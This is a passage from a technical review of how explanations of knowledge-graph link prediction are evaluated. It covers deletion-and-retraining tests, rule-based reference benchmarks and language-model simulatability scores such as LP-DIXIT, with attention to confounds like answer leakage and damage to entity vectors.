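The rule-based method did as well as Kelpie on DistMult and ConvE but much worse on TransE. Wehner and colleagues looked at individual explanations and found that TransE relied mostly on inverse relations. Kelpie and Data Poisoning consistently identified these, while the rule-based method sometimes picked other plausible patterns that had less effect on TransE's predictions. This is good evidence that access to the model can help and that the deletion test can detect the benefit. However, each model had its own set of 30 predictions, so the comparison between models isn't clean.

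A cleaner check would extract explanations of the same prediction from two models, such as TransE and ComplEx, then delete each explanation in turn and retrain both models after each deletion. If deleting TransE's explanation lowers the prediction's score much more in TransE than in ComplEx, and the reverse holds for ComplEx's explanation, then the explanations capture something particular to each model. If each deletion lowers the score equally in both models, the explanations may identify useful data, or the models may depend on the same facts.

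Queries on which the models disagree are more informative. Suppose TransE answers Italy and ComplEx answers France. An evaluator can explain each model's first choice and test whether that explanation reduces the model's margin more than the other explanation does. An explainer that ignores the model can still find facts that support either country, but it can't identify why one model gave more weight to the evidence for Italy.

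There are enough such queries to make this practical. Méroué and colleagues studied a dozen models and counted a model as successful on a query if any of its runs ranked the correct answer first. Nearly 20% of the queries in FB15k-237 and about 15% of those in WN18RR had only one to three successful models. The choice of models also matters because some succeed on similar queries. DistMult and ComplEx tended to get the same queries right on FB15k-237, so it is unsurprising if an explanation carries over between them, while NBFNet differed more from the others. Two runs of one model can also disagree, so the check should use queries that each model answers consistently across seeds.

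### General damage to an entity

A deletion can also overturn a prediction by making the entity's vector worse for every prediction that uses it. If Mara has only three facts and someone deletes two, the retrained model has to learn her vector from the chess fact alone. Italy's score may then drop because the vector contains little information about Mara, and the scores for her predicted profession, languages and party would drop too.

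This is a serious possibility on sparse graphs. On WN18RR, Kelpie's necessary explanations for ComplEx contain nearly as many facts as the average entity has in the training set. Unless the tested entities are unusually well connected, many of these deletions remove most of the training facts about an entity, which makes it less impressive that nearly all the predictions then lost first place.

Tests that delete a single fact are less affected by general damage to the model. In Betz and colleagues' results for ComplEx on WN18RR, deleting a random neighbouring fact lowered Hits@1 by 9 points more than retraining without deleting anything. Those 9 points include both general damage and cases where the random choice happened to be the important fact. Deleting the fact chosen by the rules lowered Hits@1 by 78 points, so general damage can't explain most of that loss.

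Sun and colleagues found that deleting facts attached to the head usually lowers MRR more than deleting facts attached to the tail. When they deleted up to four facts, MRR fell by an average of 66% for the head and 50% for the tail. They explain that tails are often hubs, such as New York, with so many connections that losing a few has little effect. General damage to an entity's vector would produce the same pattern, since the vector of a poorly connected entity is easier to disrupt.

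KGEPrisma's best results raise the same concern. For DistMult on FB15k-237, two versions of the method lowered the MRR to 0.00, compared with 0.37 for Kelpie and 0.84 for plain retraining. An MRR that rounds to zero means that at least half of the correct answers ranked outside the top 100. KGEPrisma deletes every fact that fits its chosen rule for a prediction, while the random control deletes a single path of two facts. Wehner and colleagues don't report whether other predictions about the same entities also collapsed, so the low MRR could be due to precise explanations or simply to large ones.

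Checking for general damage takes little extra work, because the retrained models already exist:

1. Before deleting anything, choose other correct predictions about Mara that should not depend on f1 or f2, such as her membership of a chess club.
2. Delete f1 and f2, retrain, and record the change in every prediction's rank or margin.
3. Do the same after deleting two random facts about Mara.

If deleting the two facts moves Italy from rank 1 to rank 40 but leaves the chess club at rank 1, the facts are specific evidence for Mara's nationality. If the chess club also falls to about rank 40, the deletion has mainly damaged Mara's vector. The random deletions show how much damage to expect from losing any two facts.

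The other predictions are hard to choose. Her profession would be a bad choice because a seat in parliament is evidence for that too, so a drop in its score wouldn't indicate general damage. There may also be too few predictions to choose from. FB15k-237 has about 1.4 test facts per entity, but WN18RR has only one for every 13 entities. On WN18RR, researchers would have to set aside more facts before the original training, leaving even fewer for entities that already have little data. Facts that remain in the training data are a poor substitute, since the retrained model has learned them directly and may score them highly even if it can't predict anything new about the entity.

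### Misranked circuits in language models

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models, shows how an evaluation can rank the wrong explanation above a better one. It examines circuits, small sets of connected components inside a neural network that supposedly carry out a task. The usual test replaces the signals outside the circuit with signals from another prompt, averages over many prompts, or zeros, then measures how closely the output matches the whole model's.

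Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equal-sized circuits on 14 tasks. Four tasks used pretrained language models with circuits that earlier researchers had identified, and ten used partly artificial models whose computations are known. For each pair, they checked whether the circuit that did worse at reproducing the model's behaviour on new prompts had the better faithfulness score.

The score often ranked the worse of two circuits higher. This happened in 13% to 24% of pairs of circuits found by four automated methods in the pretrained models, even when the replacement signals came from real prompts. Geng and colleagues also compared the known circuits in the artificial models with altered copies. In these comparisons, the error rate was at most 9% with signals from real prompts, but it reached 77% on one task when the signals were replaced with zeros. Some altered copies scored higher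 than the known circuit while reproducing far less of the model's behaviour.

They propose that replacing the outside signals changes the conditions in which the circuit operates, so a circuit's score partly depends on how well it copes with the replacements. They tested this by restoring some of the original signals in 100 misranked pairs, which corrected the ranking in 96. They had selected pairs with persistent errors and tried up to 50 restorations for each, so the result shows that altered conditions contribute to such errors, but not that they cause 96% of them. Their standard for a better circuit is also based on behaviour, and a circuit can reproduce the model's answers without being the mechanism the model uses.

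These experiments didn't involve knowledge graphs. Their lesson applies most directly to edge masking, where a trained network also runs with part of its normal input missing. *RAW-Explainer* (2025) tries to reduce this problem for knowledge graphs by evaluating explanations with a second network, trained on graphs with random edges removed. However, this second network didn't make the prediction being explained.

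Retraining an embedding model largely avoids the problem, so the faulty filter is the closer parallel for retraining. There too, predictions fell because the evaluation conditions had changed, although the model had not.

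## Checking explanations against known answers and users' predictions

An explanation of a link prediction can be faithful to the model, correct as an argument for the predicted fact, or useful to the person who reads it. The deletion test assesses faithfulness. Researchers also compare explanations with reference answers, which mainly measures correctness. Others check whether an explanation helps someone guess the model's prediction, which is closer to measuring usefulness. Neither of these checks involves retraining, so random differences between training runs don't add noise to the result.

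### Reference explanations generated by rules

Halliwell, Gandon and Lecue (2021), in *A Simplified Benchmark for Non-ambiguous Explanations of Knowledge Graph Link Prediction*, built two graphs of royal families in which many facts come with an explanation. They wrote a few logical rules, such as "a parent's parent is a grandparent", and ran a reasoner, a program that applies the rules to the known facts. From (Princess Marie Anne, has parent, Louis XIV) and (Louis XIV, has parent, Anne of Austria), the reasoner derives (Princess Marie Anne, has grandparent, Anne of Austria) and records the two parent facts as the reference explanation. All 7,736 grandparent facts in one of the graphs, Royalty-30k, come from this rule. For a marriage, the reference explanation is the same fact with the spouses swapped.

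Each generated fact has exactly one reference. The main score is the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of facts the explanation and the reference share, divided by the number that appear in either. If the reference is one fact and an explainer returns 20 facts including that one, the score is 1/20 = 0.05.

A sequel, by Halliwell, Gandon and Lecue (2022), in *A Simplified Benchmark for Ambiguous Explanations of Knowledge Graph Link Prediction*, allows several references per fact. It covers six family relations among French royalty, with three to nine possible explanations for each, and counts the best match. In both studies the model was RGCN, a graph neural network, and the explainers were GNNExplainer and ExplaiNE, which estimates how a prediction changes when a neighbouring link becomes weaker or disappears. The Jaccard scores were:

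| Explainer | Royalty-30k: spouses | Royalty-30k: grandparents | Royalty-30k: all | French royalty: all (best match) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.328 | 0.133 | 0.174 | 0.110 |
| ExplaiNE | 0.388 | 0.135 | 0.216 | 0.174 |

These are low scores. In the 2021 tests, GNNExplainer always included the reference facts, but its explanations contained up to 20 facts on average.

A low score doesn't show what went wrong. Halliwell (2022), in *Evaluating Explanations of Relational Graph Convolutional Network Link Predictions on Knowledge Graphs*, points out that the explainer may be flawed or the network may never have learned the relevant information. A third possibility is that the network reached the right answer using facts other than those in the reference explanation. Suppose the training data list Louis XIII as Marie Anne's grandfather and as Anne of Austria's husband. A network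 could predict from those two facts that Anne is Marie Anne's grandmother. An explainer that reported them would be faithful but would score 0. The reasoner that produced the reference explanations would score 1, the maximum, without any access to the network.

The objection is weakest for marriages. This network scores triples with DistMult, which is symmetric, so the prediction very likely depended on the reverse fact that serves as the reference. ExplaiNE still returned that fact only 57% of the time. For the predicted marriage of Albert III of Everstein to Richeza of Poland, it returned Richeza's marriage to a king of León and Castile instead of the reverse fact.

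Another option is to change the network. *Impact of Injecting Ground Truth Explanations on Relational Graph Convolutional Networks* describes adding a penalty to the training loss, based on prior knowledge of the reference explanations. If the penalty works, the references should describe that network better, but they wouldn't be a better guide to networks trained in the usual way.

### LinkLogic's family benchmark

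Kumar-Singh, Polleti and colleagues (2024), in *LinkLogic*, published a benchmark of 6,260 parent facts from FB13, together with an explainer. Their references are paths, each with a confidence of 1 or 0.5. For (Maria Mozart, parent, Leopold Mozart), they include:

- Maria's sibling is Wolfgang, and Wolfgang's parent is Leopold (confidence 1).
- Maria's parent is Anna, and Anna's spouse is Leopold (confidence 0.5).

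The path through Wolfgang guarantees the answer because the benchmark defines siblings as people who share exactly two parents. The path through Anna doesn't guarantee it, since a mother's husband may not be the father. The benchmark also gives credit for single steps along these paths. FB13 has no sibling relation, so Kumar-Singh and colleagues made a second version of the graph with 4,130 sibling facts.

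LinkLogic explains the predictions of a trained ComplEx model. It adds random noise to the vectors of Maria and Leopold 1,000 times and records how the prediction's score and the scores of nearby paths change. A regression then selects the paths that best account for the changes in the prediction's score. On the benchmark, LinkLogic's top path was about 40% more relevant than the top path from a simple method that ranks paths by their own scores. For families with two children, LinkLogic ranked the reverse fact (Leopold, child, Maria) or its equivalent first in 95% of the cases where it was available.

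Kumar-Singh and colleagues separately measured fidelity to the model, defined as the share of the variation in the prediction's score that the regression explains on held-out noise. Fidelity was 0.70 for the Mozart example but averaged only 0.29 for true facts across all 13 relations. An explanation can therefore be relevant by the benchmark's standard and still account for little of the variation in the score.

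Scoring explanations against a reference list can penalize a faithful one. LinkLogic may use triples that are missing from the graph if ComplEx gives them a high score. To explain why Edith Frank is Anne Frank's parent, it used (Anne Frank, spouse, Margot Frank), although Margot was Anne's sister. Kumar-Singh and colleagues suspect that ComplEx used "spouse" because the graph had no sibling relation and both relations are symmetric. Similar pairs appeared in the explanations of 10 predictions, and once the graph had a sibling relation, the retrained model assigned 6 of the 10 to it. The benchmark gives the false spouse triple no credit, even though it may well describe how ComplEx connected the two sisters.

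The references also include facts from the validation and test sets, which the model never trained on. With 80% of the facts in the training set, only about 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of two-step paths would consist entirely of training facts. The benchmark records which set each fact belongs to, so users can filter out the validation and test facts.

These benchmarks are all reasonable tests of whether an explanation is a good argument for a family relation, but they would test faithfulness only if the model were already known to use the reference route.

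### Guessing the model's prediction

Simulatability is how well someone can predict a model's output. Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi (2025), in *LP-DIXIT*, apply the idea to link prediction and use a language model as a stand-in for the user, since user studies are expensive and domain experts are hard to find. The language model answers the same query twice, once without the explanation and once with it. The change in simulatability is

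$$F(q, x) = \mathbb{1}[S(q, x) = LP(q)] - \mathbb{1}[S(q, \varnothing) = LP(q)]$$

Here $q$ is the query, $x$ is the explanation, $LP(q)$ is the link prediction model's answer and $S$ is the language model's answer. Each bracket equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose the link prediction model completes (Mara, nationality, ?) with Italy, but the language model predicts France when it has no explanation. If the birthplace (f1) changes the language model's prediction to Italy, that explanation scores 1 − 0 = +1. If the chess fact (f3) leaves the prediction at France, it scores 0. If the language model had already predicted Italy without an explanation, no explanation could score above 0, and one that changed the prediction to France would score −1.

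With a single command, the GRainsaCK library trains the link prediction models, selects top-ranked predictions, runs the explainers, queries the language model and computes the results. Barile and colleagues recommend looking at the shares of +1, 0 and −1 as well as the average. An average of 0 could mean that no explanation had any effect, or that half helped and half did harm.

Under the published prompt, the language model has to complete the triple so that it is true. The prompt doesn't mention the link prediction model. This makes no difference when the prediction is correct, because the prediction is then the true answer. But when the prediction is wrong, an explanation can score +1 only if it leads the language model to make the same mistake.

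Barile and colleagues report an "overall agreement" between LP-DIXIT and user evaluations. According to Barile (2025), in *Neural-Semantic Methods for Link Prediction and Explanation in Knowledge Graphs*, the human data came from Halliwell and colleagues' French royalty benchmark, for which 42 people rated how intuitive each type of explanation was. GRainsaCK sorts these ratings by quantile into −1, 0 and +1, so a human −1 means that an explanation was rated among the least intuitive, not that it misled anyone.

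So the agreement is with ratings of persuasiveness, and those 42 people never had to guess what a model would predict. *Link Prediction and Explanations on Knowledge Graphs* (d'Amato, 2025) lists a dedicated user study among the next steps, and it seems the most important one.

### Why users' predictions and deletion favour different explainers

Barile and colleagues compared explainers and concluded that "less is more", because single-fact explanations were the most effective. In deletion tests, by contrast, explanations that combine several facts score better.

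Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi (2026) report more detailed figures in *LPX-AbPoint*, where they used LP-DIXIT to compare a new explainer with existing ones. They took 100 correct, top-ranked predictions for each combination of link prediction model and graph. The language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, chose from the link prediction model's top 20 candidates. The table averages their results for ComplEx and ConvE on four graphs. It leaves out TransE, to which they could not apply CRIAGE.

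| Explainer | What it returns | Helpful (+1) | Harmful (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPX-AnyBURL | A learned rule and the facts it needs | 65% | 1.5% |
| LPX-AbPoint | Schema rules with existing or hypothetical facts | 49% | 0.9% |
| CRIAGE | One fact with the same tail as the prediction | 48% | 0.9% |
| Kelpie++ | Up to two groups of facts about the head | 15% | 4.4% |
| Imagine | Hypothetical facts about the head | 13% | 3.1% |
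| Data Poisoning | One fact about the head | 9% | 5.5% |

CRIAGE did worst in most of the deletion tests, but it beats Kelpie++ (a variant of Kelpie that groups related facts) in all eight combinations. Returning a single fact can't explain this, because Data Poisoning does the same and never beats Kelpie++, even when TransE is included.

A better explanation is that CRIAGE's facts reveal the answer. For the prediction that Nyenrode University is an organization, CRIAGE returned the fact that AGH University is an organization. A language model that has just read the word "organization" will probably pick it from the 20 candidates. Data Poisoning returned the fact that Nyenrode is located in Breukelen, and this fact doesn't hint at the answer.

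The Mara example shows how the two tests can give different results. The guesses in this table are invented, and the fourth row uses the earlier CRIAGE example.

| Explanation | Language model's guess | Change in simulatability | Fall in Italy's score after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 (born in Turin) | Italy | +1 | 0.5 |
| f1 and f2 (sits in Italian parliament) | Italy | +1 | 4.0 |
| f3 (plays chess) | France | 0 | 0.1 |
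| (Luca, nationality, Italy) | Italy | +1 | about 0.2 |

Both sets of results can be right because they measure different things. A reader needs only one good clue to guess Italy, so a second clue doesn't raise the score, but overturning the model's prediction requires removing both f1 and f2. The fact about Luca gives the reader a hint, though it has almost no effect on the model's prediction.

The opposite case matters more for finding errors. If the link prediction model had learned an accidental association between chess and Italy, f3 would be the faithful explanation. The language model hasn't learned that association, so it would probably still predict France, and LP-DIXIT would score f3 at 0.

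Some researchers treat simulatability as a form of faithfulness. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) cites the view that simulatability is the special case of faithfulness in which a person or a language model does the predicting. This view is more convincing if the reader has to predict answers to new questions. In *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for explanations of language models, the predictor sees explanations of other examples but never of the one it is tested on, so that the explanation can't give away the answer. For Mara, this would mean giving the language model explanations of other politicians' predicted nationalities and then asking it about hers.

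*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) avoids leaks differently, by using only explanations that highlight parts of the input. This isn't possible in link prediction, where the input is just "Mara" and "nationality", so every training fact in an explanation is new information.

### The language model's own knowledge

A language model may also know the answer already. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found this to be a serious problem when they used language models to simulate text classifiers. They balanced the test so that the classifier was wrong half the time, so always giving the true answer would score 0.5. With only a task description and the class names, the language models scored above 0.7 on several datasets, and adding explanations changed little. In one test with dentists, physicians and surgeons,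 a method that described "dentist" with words like "dentistry" and "teeth" scored 0.712, and so did one that offered "scholarship" and "professor". Telling the language model to imitate the classifier generally lowered the scores.

LP-DIXIT subtracts the score without an explanation, which removes some of this effect. The published figures also limit how many predictions the language model could have got right unaided. LPX-AnyBURL scored +1 on 97 of 100 predictions for ConvE on a version of YAGO3-10. The language model must have got those 97 wrong without an explanation, so it got at most 3 right unaided. The same reasoning gives upper limits between 21 and 57 for the other 11 combinations. Prior knowledge therefore left plenty of room for explanations to help, and it limited all the explainers equally because they were tested on the same predictions.

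A figure of 3 is below the average of 5 that random choices among 20 candidates would give. Perhaps many of the questions had several true answers. For example, "University" would be a sensible answer for Nyenrode, but it wouldn't match the prediction.

Prior knowledge can still favour some explanations by filling in missing steps. A language model given "born in Turin" can supply the fact that Turin is in Italy, so f1 is enough. A reader who had never heard of Turin would also need (Turin, located in, Italy). This probably gives short explanations an advantage that they wouldn't have with every human reader.

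General knowledge doesn't seem to explain CRIAGE's lead, though. Two of the four graphs are specialized and identify many entities by technical codes, which should make general knowledge less useful. CRIAGE still helped in about 46% of cases on those graphs, compared with 12% for Kelpie++. On the two YAGO graphs, CRIAGE helped in 51% of cases and Kelpie++ in 19%.

Replacing all names with codes would not fully solve the problem. When Poché and colleagues hid the class names, an "explanation" that simply named the predicted class beat every real method. Similarly, if Turin became E52 and Italy became E9 in Mara's case, (Mara, born in, E52) would be useless on its own, but (Luca, nationality, E9) would still reveal the answer.

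They recommend including a baseline that deliberately leaks the answer. GRainsaCK already has most of what this requires, because one of its random baselines picks facts that involve the predicted tail. If random facts about Italy helped the language model as often as CRIAGE's did, CRIAGE's score would be no evidence that it chooses facts well. They also recommend over-sampling the link prediction model's mistakes, which would help to distinguish guessing the prediction from knowing the truth.

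### Explanations with facts that are not in the graph

Some explanations contain statements that the graph lacks, because knowledge graphs are incomplete and the best reason for a prediction may be missing. The explainer Imagine, from the same group in Bari, generates such statements by grouping similar entities. In d'Amato's example, the graph puts Milan, Rome and Paris in one group and Italy and France in another, with the relation "city in" between the groups. Imagine then proposes both (Milan, city in, Italy) and (Milan, city in, France) as candidates for explaining why Milan is located in Italy.

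LPX-AbPoint instead looks for a hypothesis that would make the prediction follow logically:

1. It selects a few missing statements about the head and the tail as candidates, using the similarity of their vectors.
2. It searches for a smallest set of candidates that, together with the graph and its schema (general rules such as "every school is an organization"), implies the prediction. The set must not contradict the graph.
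3. It traces which rules and facts the proof used, and returns those as the explanation.

For Nyenrode, it returned the rule that every school is an organization and the hypothesis that Nyenrode is a school.

The deletion test can't score that hypothesis because the statement was never in the training data, so the model can't have learned from it directly. Adding the statement and retraining would show what the model would predict with extra data, which is a different question. Barile reports that, in a retraining test, Imagine beat Kelpie and Kelpie++ on wrong predictions but did worse on correct ones, and suggests that using a test designed for existing facts may partly explain the worse results.

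Barile and colleagues therefore evaluate LPX-AbPoint with LP-DIXIT. They write that the two methods with additional knowledge, LPX-AbPoint and LPX-AnyBURL, consistently outperform the rest. This slightly overstates LPX-AbPoint's results, since CRIAGE did better in three of the eight combinations where both ran. LPX-AbPoint is also slow. Its average time per explanation ranges from about two minutes to almost an hour, while CRIAGE's rounds to zero seconds.

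The leak affects this comparison too, including the three methods at the top of the table. A proof that Nyenrode is an organization has to mention organizations, so LPX-AbPoint's explanations name the answer almost by design. LPX-AnyBURL's rules lead to the answer, and CRIAGE's facts contain it.

LPX-AbPoint's explanations depend on the link prediction model only through the choice of candidates. LPX-AbPoint could give the same reason for Nyenrode whether the prediction came from ComplEx or TransE. The reason may be correct and may help a reader decide whether to accept the fact, but it isn't evidence of what either model learned.
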